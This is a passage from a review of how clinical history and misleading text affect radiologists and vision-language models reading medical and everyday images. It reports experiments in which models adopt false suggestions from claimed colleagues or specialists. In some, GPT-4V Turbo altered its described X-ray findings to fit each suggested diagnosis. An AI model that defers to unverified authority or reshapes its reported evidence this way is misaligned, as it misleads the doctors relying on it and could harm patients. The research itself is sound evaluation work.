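The error is most serious when the film looks clear. The probability of pneumonia is then only 18%, but a doctor who counts the history twice thinks it is very likely. These figures assume that the radiologist used the whole history and the doctor uses all of it again. In practice, the overlap is probably partial, and a doctor who knows that the radiologist saw the history can allow for it. But a doctor who reads "findings suspicious for pneumonia" in a report can't tell how much of the suspicion came from the film.

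Irwig and colleagues propose a fairer way to compare informed and blind readings, which is to combine each with the prior information and compare the two combinations. Whoever makes the decision then has the prior information either way, and the only difference is whether the radiologist also had it while looking at the image. Researchers can combine a reading with the prior information using a simple rule, such as treating a patient as positive if either is suspicious, or using logistic regression, which estimates from the data how much weight each deserves. If the informed reading largely repeats the prior information, the regression can give that information less additional weight. A doctor on a ward has no such formula, so informed readings may be less useful there than in the analysis.

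*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* tested this on ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, using a mammogram as the prior information. The data seem to come from *The Influence Of Knowledge Of Mammography Findings* (2005), in which two radiologists read the ultrasound scans of 480 women, first without the mammograms and then with them. With the mammogram, one radiologist's sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 86.7%, but specificity fell from 89.7% to 85.4%. In *New methods*, the usual comparison gave a 4.6% gain in the area under the curve, but the fairer comparison gave much smaller differences. A mammogram gives far more prior information than a line on a request form, so the gain from an ordinary history might not shrink as much.

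Some of the evidence for history withstands this objection. In Berbaum's 1994 experiment, readers who got the history after viewing the film did worse than those who got it before, even though both had the same information by the end. The experiments on injured limbs withstand the objection for a different reason. Almost everyone with an injured foot has a painful spot, whether or not a bone is broken, so the location of the pain is weak evidence of a fracture by itself. It helps mainly by making the reader look harder at the right part of the film, and the treating doctor cannot get that benefit afterwards by adjusting a probability. Song's large gain is still open to the objection because neither reason applies to it.

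### Blind first, or history first

Many radiologists prefer to look at a film before they know why the doctor ordered it. Test and his co-authors explain that these radiologists do not want to focus on the expected finding and miss something else. Another reason is that the doctor can combine a blind reading with the history without counting the history twice.

Earlier reports on the same patient are a particular worry. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) attributes much anchoring to overreliance on them. It describes a woman whose radiologist in 2015 judged specks of calcium in her breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist thought them suspicious, and a biopsy found an early form of cancer. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, also report that radiologists can overlook breast cancer in mammograms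 when they have prior diagnostic information.

Those who want the history from the start argue that the image alone is often ambiguous. Chilcote, in *Clinical History and Radiology*, compares such an image to the drawing that most people see as a vase until someone tells them to look for two faces. But the analogy also supports the opposing view, because a radiologist told to look for a disease can likewise find it. A better argument is that a radiologist who does not know the question may not answer it. In one of the studies that Castillo and colleagues review, reports on children's X-rays gave the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when clinicians asked about it, but in only 4 of 13 when they didn't. In another, radiologists described the arteries running through the neck bones in every case when asked to, and in none otherwise.

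Withholding the history also takes up radiologists' time. In *No, I Won't Tell You What's Wrong*, a Diagnostic Imaging columnist complains about doctors who withhold clinical details until the radiologist has filed a formal report. The radiologist must then read the scan again and add a correction, while the first report stays in the medical record as a possible legal liability. This objection doesn't apply when radiologists can choose when to open the history.

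*The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (2021) recommends that people who report on X-rays develop a strategy for when to consult the history, and that novices learn how it can bias them. Teaching may not be enough, as Brady notes that procedures for correcting bias have failed to reduce diagnostic errors in other specialties. But novices also benefit most from having a history, if Schön's single trainee is typical, and Song and colleagues advised beginners in particular to obtain one whenever they read a film.

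The content of the history may matter as much as when the radiologist reads it. Schön's team removed suspected diagnoses from the requests, and Houssami's team told radiologists about a woman's symptoms but not how strongly her doctor suspected cancer. Both still found gains. A hospital could therefore show radiologists the symptoms and their location at the start, and the referring doctor's opinion and earlier reports only after a first look at the image. Neither team compared this with showing everything at once, and a suspected diagnosis can itself help, as it did in Berbaum's 1986 experiment. Loy and Irwig asked researchers to estimate how accurate the clinical information in their experiments was, and a hospital would need to do the same for its own requests before deciding what to hold back.

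## Ten vision-language models given false text beside an image

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models from 2024 on the same images with no text, true text and false text. The models keep nothing from one separate prompt to the next, so the tests did not need the long gaps that experiments on radiologists require. The paper concluded that vision-language models show "blind faith in text", but its figures support that description for only some of the ten models.

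### True, false and irrelevant text

The test had 5,500 questions: 1,000 about everyday photographs, 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 maths problems with figures, and 2,500 that asked which brand a web page belonged to. For the photographs, documents and maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a true description and a false one, each enough to answer the question without the image. For example, one question asked which green vegetable was on a pizza. The true description mentioned pepper slices, and the false one mentioned broccoli florets. A third kind of text was a Wikipedia passage on an unrelated subject. The passage for the pizza question was about a Kentucky politician's schooling.

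A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors. With that warning and a clear photograph, there is little reason to follow the text over the image. The true descriptions, like the reliable context in *MC-CXR*, were included to identify any model that ignored all text.

Each model answered every question from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. Deng and colleagues then took the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differed and calculated the text preference ratio:

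text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

Suppose a model's text answer and image answer differ on 200 questions. Given both sources, it repeats its text answer on 90 of them, repeats its image answer on 60 and gives another answer on 50. Its text preference ratio is 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%, although it gives its text answer on only 45% of the 200 questions.

The ratio excludes answers that match neither source, and it does not depend on which source was right. A model that misreads a photograph and then accepts a correct description raises its ratio as much as one that abandons a correct reading for a false description. The ratio therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

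### Large differences between models

These are the results for photographs with false text. The number in a model's name, such as the 7 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Text preference ratio | Accuracy from image alone | Accuracy with false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 78.4% | 70.8% |
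| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 85.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 69.8% | 51.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 76.3% | 49.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 42.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4% | 81.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 79.5% | 28.7% |

Even in 2024, not every model deferred to the text. False text lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and about eight for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet became slightly more accurate, but its accuracy also rose with the irrelevant passages (to 70.9%), so the false descriptions probably did not help it. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy stayed at 79.4% with irrelevant text, so its drop with false text came from what the descriptions claimed rather than from the extra words.

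Deng and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download, generally deferred to the text more than commercial ones. But GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, the cheaper commercial models, were closer to the open models than to the larger models from their own companies.

The ratio alone can mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B has almost the same ratio as GPT-4o, yet it lost 35 points of accuracy. Either many of its answers matched neither the image nor the text, or the exact-match test missed answers that followed the text in different words.

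Claude Sonnet was less robust on the maths problems, where its ratio was 29.1% and false text reduced its accuracy from 56.3% to 49.3%. GPT-4o's ratio there was 49.0%, and its accuracy fell from 58.9% to 41.2%. Even without text, both models were less accurate on these problems than on photographs, so there was more room for text to help, but the false text lowered their accuracy further.

A model that uses text well should follow true text more often than false text. On photographs, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 49.9% with true descriptions and 9.6% with false ones. This is likely because a true description mostly contradicts the model's answer when the model has misread the photograph, and its confidence is probably lower in those cases. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratios were nearly equal, at 86.3% with true descriptions and 85.5% with false ones.

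LLaVA-NeXT-7B would still benefit from text that was reliable enough. With true descriptions, its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 92.3%. If a share p of the descriptions is true, its expected accuracy is 92.3p + 28.7(1 − p), which exceeds 79.5% only when p is above about 80%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 41%.

### What made models follow the text

Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT deferred to the text less often, but only the step from 7B to 13B made the model better at distinguishing true text from false. Between those two versions, the ratio for false text fell from 85.5% to 74.4%, while the ratio for true text stayed at about 86%. The 34B version followed both kinds less often, but the gap between them stayed at about 12 points.

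Models also followed text more often the more relevant it seemed to the question. Deng and colleagues tested this by using a word-matching search to find passages that resembled the question to different degrees but were unconnected to the photograph. With the closest matches, Molmo-7B-D's ratio was above 10%, although the passages could not help it answer.

Models also tended to follow whichever source gave them the answer with higher confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its own answer when it had only the image or only the text. Models favoured the text when confidence was high for the text answer and low for the image answer, and favoured the image when the reverse was true. When confidence was low for both, they often gave a third answer. "Blind faith" is an odd name for this behaviour because a sensible reader does roughly the same, although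 a model can have high confidence in an answer it took from a false sentence.

Phi-3.5, the only model tested for the effect of order, relied more on all three kinds of text when the text came before the image. Deng and colleagues argue mathematically that training on far more text than images could produce this bias toward text.

Telling the models to focus on the image helped only a little. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 14.2% with this instruction, compared with 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text. The image instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 34.3%.

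### Training models to doubt the text

Fine-tuning, or further training, on 1,000 examples worked much better. The examples were split equally among text-only questions, ordinary image questions, and image questions with true, false or irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 50.8% to 82.7%.

The fine-tuned models made less use of true text. With true descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.6% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 92.8% to 87.0%. Fine-tuning improves LLaVA-NeXT-7B's overall accuracy only if more than about one description in ten is false. If only one in twenty were false, the original model would average about 89% and the fine-tuned one about 87%. The training set had as many false descriptions as true ones, which may have taught the models to rely on text too little when few descriptions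 are false.

Without the text-only questions, models tended to reject text indiscriminately. The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on documents rose from 80.8% to 89.0%, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on maths problems hardly changed (41.0% to 41.6%). Some of what the models learned may therefore apply only to short descriptions of everyday photographs.

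### Newer models

More recent models also vary widely in how often false text misleads them, and the wording of the text matters a great deal. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, selected 920 questions about photographs that all 11 of their models answered correctly from the image, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. Since every model started at 100%, its loss of accuracy is its switch-to-wrong rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong after the message. After one message, this rate averaged 48% and ranged from 15% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it also wrote the messages.

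GPT-4o's rate of 30% is an average of oddly uneven results. It kept at least 79% of its correct answers when the message made a logical argument, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion, but only 26% when the message merely insisted on the wrong answer. Insistence provides no evidence about a photograph, so GPT-4o seems to have been giving in to the user more than weighing a source. The passages in *Words or Vision*, which came with a warning, put less of this pressure on a model.

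Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 499 ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was 64.0% without text and 39.1% with a confident false sentence, even though the prompt instructed it to prioritize the image. With a hedged false sentence, for example that the scene "resembles" something, the model's accuracy was 64.1%.

The more striking result is harder to interpret. On 499 images of odd scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% without text and 7.9% with false text. But the questions were often about what is usual. For an image of ice cream in a microwave, the question was what food people usually heat in a microwave, and the scoring counted "ice cream" as correct. "Leftovers" is a reasonable answer, with or without misleading text. The other five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher on the odd scenes with false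 text than without it. Perhaps the text, or the added instruction to favour the image, made it clearer that the question was about the picture.

GPT-5.1's score also depended heavily on which model wrote the false text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the odd scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%.

Prompts had a much larger effect on GPT-5.1 than on Qwen2-VL-7B in the earlier experiment. GPT-5.1's score on the odd scenes rose from 7.9% to 73.5% when it was asked to list the visual and textual evidence separately before answering. It reached 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the text, then used that description to judge the text. The second method resembles the advice that radiologists should look at the film before reading the history. Like that advice, it can backfire, and it lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, an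 open model, from 77.8% to 68.0%.

### The easier source usually wins

Whether a model relies more on the text or the image can change with the difficulty of the task. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes a 2025 experiment with six models. In one task, an equation and a plotted curve disagreed about one of the places where a polynomial equals zero. The models relied almost entirely on the text for the simplest equations, but tended to use the plot for equations with cubes or fourth powers. In another task, the question was whether two points in a network were connected. The models relied on the written description for networks with fewer than ten links, and almost entirely on the picture for networks with 32 or more.

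In those tasks the text became harder to use because long equations take more work to solve. Making the image harder to interpret has the opposite effect. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stop correcting a false count in the prompt as the number of objects in the image increases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, varied the difficulty of both the image and the text. They made pictures of coloured shapes harder by shrinking or partly hiding the important shape, and made the text harder by replacing a colour's name with a clue, such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as they became less certain of it relative to the image.

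A model's balance point is the difference in certainty between image and text at which it is equally likely to follow either. The LLaVA models had balance points that were neutral or favoured text, while the Qwen models preferred the image even when the text was somewhat easier. The balance point separates a model's preference from its ability. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, mainly because these images were easier for it, although Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for images.

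This helps to explain the results in *Words or Vision*, where the false description stated an answer and the model had to work out the competing answer from the image. Barua and colleagues reused its false descriptions of photographs and documents to test newer open models. When the images and text were undamaged, the text supplied on average between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, judged by each model's confidence.

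But the strength of the evidence does not fully explain which source a model favours. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) estimated how much weight four open models gave to text and images after allowing for the strength of the evidence in each. Two LLaVA models gave text 1.23 and 1.32 times as much weight as images. Qwen2-VL gave text 0.94 times as much weight, and InternVL3, which favoured the image, gave it 0.68 times as much.

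Basavaraj and Chandel also found that models sometimes appear to follow the text when they actually favor a particular answer. They matched each conflict with its reverse. For example, if one photograph showed a bus and the text said "truck", another showed a truck and the text said "bus". A model that answers "bus" both times agrees with the text once, but is not consistently following it. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text both times in 41% of the pairs, and gave the same answer both times in another 41%. The text preference ratio does not use reversed pairs, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

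The kind of task also matters. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the image or the text progressively harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged image. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six reacted more strongly to damage to the chart, as did two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the damage reduced accuracy when a model had only one source. Its cause is unclear, because the arithmetic image was only a picture of a written problem, and the report stated its number outright while the model had to find the chart's number.

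The order of the sources can reverse a model's preference, though not always in the direction that Phi-3.5's results suggested. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a text passage and a picture of another passage that supported a different answer. Both answers contradicted the one the model would give on its own. The table converts their scores on one dataset into the share of answers that followed the text, out of all answers that followed either source.

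| Model | Image first, then text | Text first, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 18% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 98% | 97% |

On this dataset, eight of the 13 models switched their preferred source when the order of the image and text changed, and InternVL3-8B largely followed whichever came last. These images contained only writing, so photographs might give different results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the image in either order, and the older LLaVA model almost always followed the text, much like their counterparts in the 2024 comparison.

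## Medical image quizzes with a misleading case description

In most of those experiments, the text stated an answer to a question about an everyday picture. A medical case description normally helps with the diagnosis, and sometimes reveals it. Buckley, Diao and colleagues measured how much such descriptions help models and how much they can hurt in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023), which was later extended to models from 2024. They used the Image Challenge, an online quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which each question has a medical image and five possible answers. Some questions ask only "What is the diagnosis?", while others describe the patient in up to 128 words.

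Of the 764 images with a category label, only 219 were radiology images and 311 showed skin conditions, so the results are about medical images in general rather than scans in particular.

### How much the description gives away

OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo got 37% of 945 of these questions right from the image alone, 48% from the text alone (its text-only baseline) and 63% from both. Guessing would get 20%. The text-only baseline probably understates what the model could have guessed, because it often refused to answer a short question without an image, and refusals counted as wrong.

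Buckley and colleagues then sorted the questions into ten equal groups by length. The model's accuracy rose by a relative 10% or so from each group to the next, which would compound to about a 2.4-fold increase from the shortest group to the longest. Three other models showed similar rises. Adding the text to the image didn't improve GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy on the shortest questions, and adding the image to the text didn't improve it on the longest. On questions of intermediate length, the model did better with both than with either alone, so it was combining them to some extent.

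A model can therefore score well on such a quiz mostly by reading the text. Newer questions also tend to have more text, and GPT-4V Turbo scored 54% on those published before 2018 and 79% on those from 2018 to April 2023. Memorized answers probably don't explain the rise, because the model scored 89% on the 35 questions published after its training ended.

In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same three kinds of input. They used 200 recent questions, all with a case description, so the models' scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4V Turbo's.

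| Model | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V Turbo (945 questions) | 37% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 | 36.5% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 54% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 90% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 91.5% | 92.5% | 94% |

For the three best models, removing the image lowered scores by at most three percentage points. Qwen 3 scored higher without it, though chance could explain the difference. Results were similar on a radiology exam. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* used 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination, all with images, and OpenAI's o3 got 72% right with the images and 67% without them.

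Surprisingly, o4-mini-high hardly needed the text. If its 91.5% reflects how well it read the images, the other models' weak image reading is not a general limit of vision-language models. But the quiz and its answers are public, and some of them may have been in its training data. Zhou and colleagues also did not test cases where the text and image disagree, so their results don't show which one a model would follow when it can answer from either.

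### Whether people gain less from the text

Buckley and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that informative text did not improve human performance. If true, this would be a striking difference between people and models, and a surprising one given the many experiments in which clinical history helped radiologists.

The human scores came from visitors to the journal's website, who averaged 49%, with a median of about 90,000 answers per question. Every visitor saw the image and the text together. Buckley and colleagues compared scores on questions with long and short descriptions, without randomly assigning how much text each visitor saw. An editor may well write a longer description when the image is hard to interpret alone. If so, the text could help visitors a great deal on each question while their scores stayed level between long and short descriptions, and the large number of answers,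 which makes the 49% precise, would not correct for this.

The models' rise with question length has the same weakness. But the models also answered the same questions with and without the text, and that comparison is sound.

*Diagnostic accuracy and consistency of ChatGPT-4o in radiology* (2025) did randomize its human readers, dividing nine radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) into three groups. Each group received different information about the same 129 cases, and everyone saw five possible answers. The cases were probably hard teaching cases, because they came from the Image Challenge and a radiology society's case collection.

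| Information given with the possible answers | Residents | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 63.0% | 61.2% |
| Case description | 42.9% | 75.5% |
| Image and case description | 71.6% | 80.9% |

Residents given both the description and the image scored 8.5 points higher than those given the image alone. ChatGPT-4o gained 19.7 points from almost the same starting score. Each group had only three residents, so one strong reader could account for much of the difference between them, and the researchers deliberately didn't test it for significance. Still, this is better evidence than the website scores, and it suggests people gain from the text, though perhaps less than the model.

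### A colleague's wrong suggestion

To test misleading text, Buckley and colleagues took the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. They paired each image with each of its four wrong answers, for a total of 1,392 trials. One version of the prompt said that an "esteemed colleague" had taken the patient's history and that the symptoms "closely align" with the wrong disease. The other included a fictional case description that GPT-4 had written to "strongly" suggest that disease.

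The colleague's suggestion cut accuracy from 100% to 27%. The model chose the suggested disease in 68% of trials, which count as text overrides here, and another wrong answer in 5%. The switch-to-wrong rate was therefore 73%. With the fictional case description, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

Buckley and colleagues describe even "mild suggestions" as harmful. The colleague's sentence is mild in that it is short and lists no symptoms, but it also presents its source as reliable and reports a close match. The fictional description isn't mild, because it gives a whole history that fits the wrong disease. The model also got no warning that the history might be false, whereas the prompts in *Words or Vision* included one.

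The starting figure of 100% also overstates the model's ability, because Buckley and colleagues chose only questions it had answered correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If GPT-4V Turbo had recognized some images and guessed among five answers on the rest, a score of 37% would mean that it recognized only about 21%, and that roughly 150 of its 348 correct answers were guesses. This estimate is crude, since a model can partly recognize a disease or decline to guess, but Buckley and colleagues found that the model often switched between two answers when they repeated a question. Its score would presumably have fallen below 100% on a second attempt even without misleading text.

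Wavering can't explain most of the fall, though. Each trial had four wrong answers. The suggested one was chosen 68% of the time, and the other three together only 5%. The lucky guesses do make the behaviour look less bad, because someone who has only a hunch about an image has good reason to listen to a colleague.

The model responded differently to two of the published examples. One was a photograph of Becker's nevus, a dark patch of skin with extra hair. The model rejected all four wrong suggestions, noting for instance that one suggested disease causes pale patches, not dark ones. The other was a chest X-ray of a 23-year-old man who had been in a car crash, and it showed a pneumothorax, or air trapped outside the lung. The model accepted the colleague's wrong suggestion all four times.

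The model's explanations for the X-ray are more worrying than its wrong answers, because they changed with the colleague's suggestion even though the image stayed the same. When the colleague suggested a tear in the aorta, the model reported a widened space in the middle of the chest and no obvious signs of a fractured spine or a ruptured diaphragm. When the colleague suggested a fractured spine, it reported irregular vertebrae, and when the colleague suggested a ruptured diaphragm, it reported a disrupted diaphragm. For the fourth suggestion, a ruptured heart, it reported no classic signs in the image but still favoured the diagnosis because of the history.

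That last answer at least separates the finding from the diagnosis, so a doctor can see that the X-ray does not support the colleague's suggestion. In the other three, the suggestion has changed the reported findings, so a doctor could easily count it twice, once as the colleague's opinion and once as evidence from the X-ray. Four answers about one X-ray cannot show how common this is, but Buckley and colleagues say that GPT-4 often reinterpreted an image to fit the suggested disease.

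### Scores below chance

Nicholas Dietrich, a radiology resident at the University of Toronto, and his co-workers tested ten models on 400 questions written in the style of radiology board exams. Half of the questions were text only, and half combined text with an image. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three kinds of misleading prompt. The authority prompt added a confident, expert-sounding statement, the complexity prompt suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and the anchoring prompt added a striking but misleading fact.

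| Prompt | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25%. All three misleading prompts pushed the models' average on image questions below that. If a prompt had only distracted a model from the image, the model would have been left guessing and scored around 25%. To do worse than guessing over so many questions, it has to avoid the correct answer, and so something must be steering it towards a wrong one. The misleading statement is the only thing in the prompt that would do this. (Refusals could also pull a score below chance, but they would have to be very common to explain a score of 14.6%.)

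We can estimate how often the models took the bait. If a model adopts the suggested wrong answer on a share *a* of the questions, then:

accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy on the remaining questions

If the models were as accurate when they didn't adopt the suggestion as they were with the ordinary prompt (59.5%), their overall accuracy of 14.6% means that they adopted it about 75% of the time. If they did no better than chance (25%) when they didn't adopt it, the figure is about 42%. The true rate is probably in between. For the text questions, the first calculation gives about 25%.

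The models' response to the complexity prompt is the clearest fault. An expert's confident statement could be evidence about a patient, but a hint that the sophisticated answer is better is not, and the hint hurt performance on the image questions almost as much. Dietrich thinks training rewards models for going along with confident phrasing, so they treat it as a sign of correctness. That is plausible, but comparing prompts cannot test it.

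The report suggests that misleading language may override visual information. But the image questions were much harder for the models to begin with, and models are more easily misled when their confidence is low. A dental experiment offers some evidence that difficulty matters more than the image itself.

### When the suggestion comes from a specialist

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five models 100 image cases and 100 text cases about the mouth and jaw, in Turkish. ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, with their extra reasoning modes turned off, had to name a diagnosis without a list to choose from. For each case, the researchers picked a plausible wrong diagnosis and presented it in two prompts. In one prompt, they wrote that the finding "is thought to be associated with" the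 disease, and in the other, that a specialist in oral radiology had found it consistent with the disease.

Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with no suggestion to 35.5% with the specialist's wrong diagnosis. Among the models whose scores Geduk and colleagues single out, Gemini 3 fell the most, from 65.0% to 32.5%, and it adopted the specialist's diagnosis in 54% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by only 15.5 percentage points. ChatGPT-5.3 switched to the specialist's diagnosis in about 52% of the cases it had got right without a suggestion.

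Including an image made no significant difference overall to accuracy or to how often the models adopted the suggestion. Geduk and colleagues had tried to make the image and text sets equally difficult, whereas Dietrich's image questions were much harder than the text ones. This fits the idea that models defer more when a question is hard for them, whether or not it involves an image. It is an imperfect test, because the image cases also included a written scenario, and the questions were open-ended, whereas Dietrich's were multiple choice.

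Models had nearly three times the odds of adopting the same wrong diagnosis when it was attributed to a specialist. Deferring to a real specialist is reasonable, because a model that is right 59% of the time would usually do better by copying one, and the two specialists who set the answers for this experiment agreed on 193 of the 200 cases before discussing them. But anyone can type "a radiologist has stated", and the model has no way of checking whether it is true.

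Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 89.6 to 76.7 when the case description contained a false claim. But with the specialist's suggestion, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a doctor couldn't use the rating to tell them apart.

### Warnings, examples and reasoning

Dietrich's team tried two remedies. In the first, a "bias audit", they told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering. In the second, they showed it one example of a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it not to repeat the mistake.

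| Remedy | Gain on text questions | Gain on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 5.6% | 15.8% |
| One example | 4.0% | 24.9% |

RSNA reports the gains as percentages but probably means percentage points. The models averaged about 17% on image questions across the three misleading prompts, so the audit would raise their score to about 32% and the example would raise it to about 41%. Both scores are above chance but well below the 59.5% the models scored with the ordinary prompt.

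Every added statement in this experiment was misleading, so the gains could come from rejecting suggestions indiscriminately, as some of Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned models did.

Five of the ten models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in several steps before they answer. They were more accurate overall, and the misleading prompts hurt the other five disproportionately on image questions. Reasoning may not explain this difference, because the reasoning models may also be newer or better at reading images. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* made a closer comparison, between Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B and versions of the same models with reasoning added. It tested seven kinds of bias on 1,273 written cases and found that reasoning did not protect against them. Its cases had no images, though, so reasoning might still help a model notice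 that a picture and a description don't match.

### What the image adds for doctors and for models

All of these tests add text to an image. The reverse experiment adds an image to text, which shows how much a reader who already has a description gains from the image.

When the case description is detailed, images may add nothing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4V and GPT-4V Turbo 69 long hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for expert physicians. The models listed possible diagnoses, and a physician on the research team checked whether the lists included the right one. Adding the images either made no difference or made the lists worse. The written cases may already have reported what the scans showed, which would explain why the images didn't help but not why they sometimes made the lists worse.

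In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, Agbareia, Omar and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite kind of case. Two physicians wrote 120 short descriptions that avoided obvious clues, so that the image would matter. Three primary care physicians and two models then chose among four diagnoses, with and without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy from 39.5% to 78.8% for the primary care physicians, from 70.8% to 84.5% for GPT-4o, and from 59.5% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. They concluded that the models gain less from images than physicians do.

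The physicians' 78.8% cannot be right. The cases came in two sets, and with images the physicians scored 70.7% on the set of 100 and 71.7% on the set of 20. No average of those two numbers comes to 78.8%. Weighting each set by its number of cases gives different totals:

| Reader | Text only | Text and image | Gain in points | Share of earlier errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 41.4% | 70.9% | 29.5 | 50% |
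| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 85.8% | 15.0 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 7.5 | 20% |

The last column matters because the readers' accuracy without the image differed so much. GPT-4o was right on 71% of the cases without it, so it could gain at most 29 points, while the physicians could gain almost 59. On the corrected figures, the image removed about half of the errors for both, but it multiplied the physicians' odds of being right by about 3.4 and GPT-4o's by about 2.5. There is no single correct scale for comparing gains from such different baselines, so these results don't firmly support the claim that doctors get more from images than GPT-4o does. The claim is better supported for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which gained less on either scale.

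High text-only scores also change which cases are left to improve on. GPT-4o had probably already used the text to solve the cases where the most likely diagnosis for someone of that age with those symptoms was correct. The remaining cases may have been unusual or had images that are difficult to read. The physicians started at 41%, so they could still gain from many easy images.

The image did sometimes override the description. In a subset of 40 cases, GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in eight when given the image. In one, it first diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a history of sun exposure and a changing spot, then switched to a harmless wart-like growth when given the photograph. But nobody had told GPT-4o that the patient had melanoma, and revising its own diagnosis may be easier than contradicting a colleague's.

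Doctors had a clearer advantage in the experiment with radiology residents. Residents given both the image and the description scored 28.7 points higher than those given only the description, which means they made half as many errors. Adding the image raised ChatGPT-4o's score by 5.4 points and removed 22% of its errors, a difference that could be due to chance. The residents were training to read scans, whereas Agbareia's primary care physicians looked mostly at photographs of skin and other visible conditions. However, the residents' gain comes from comparing two groups of three people.

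## Chest X-rays paired with a wrong report or note

Unlike the invented text in those quizzes, the misleading text in Restrepo and colleagues' 2026 experiment came from real patients. They used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiology reports from a Boston hospital, and picked 500 X-rays labelled with exactly one of five abnormalities and 500 labelled as having none. More than half of the abnormal ones had either pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, or atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed. Eight models answered yes or no when asked whether disease was present, so random guessing would get about half the answers right.

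### Swapping the text, then the image

Restrepo and colleagues tested each model on each X-ray with its own text, and then with text from a patient who had the opposite label. They also kept the text and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient who had the opposite label.

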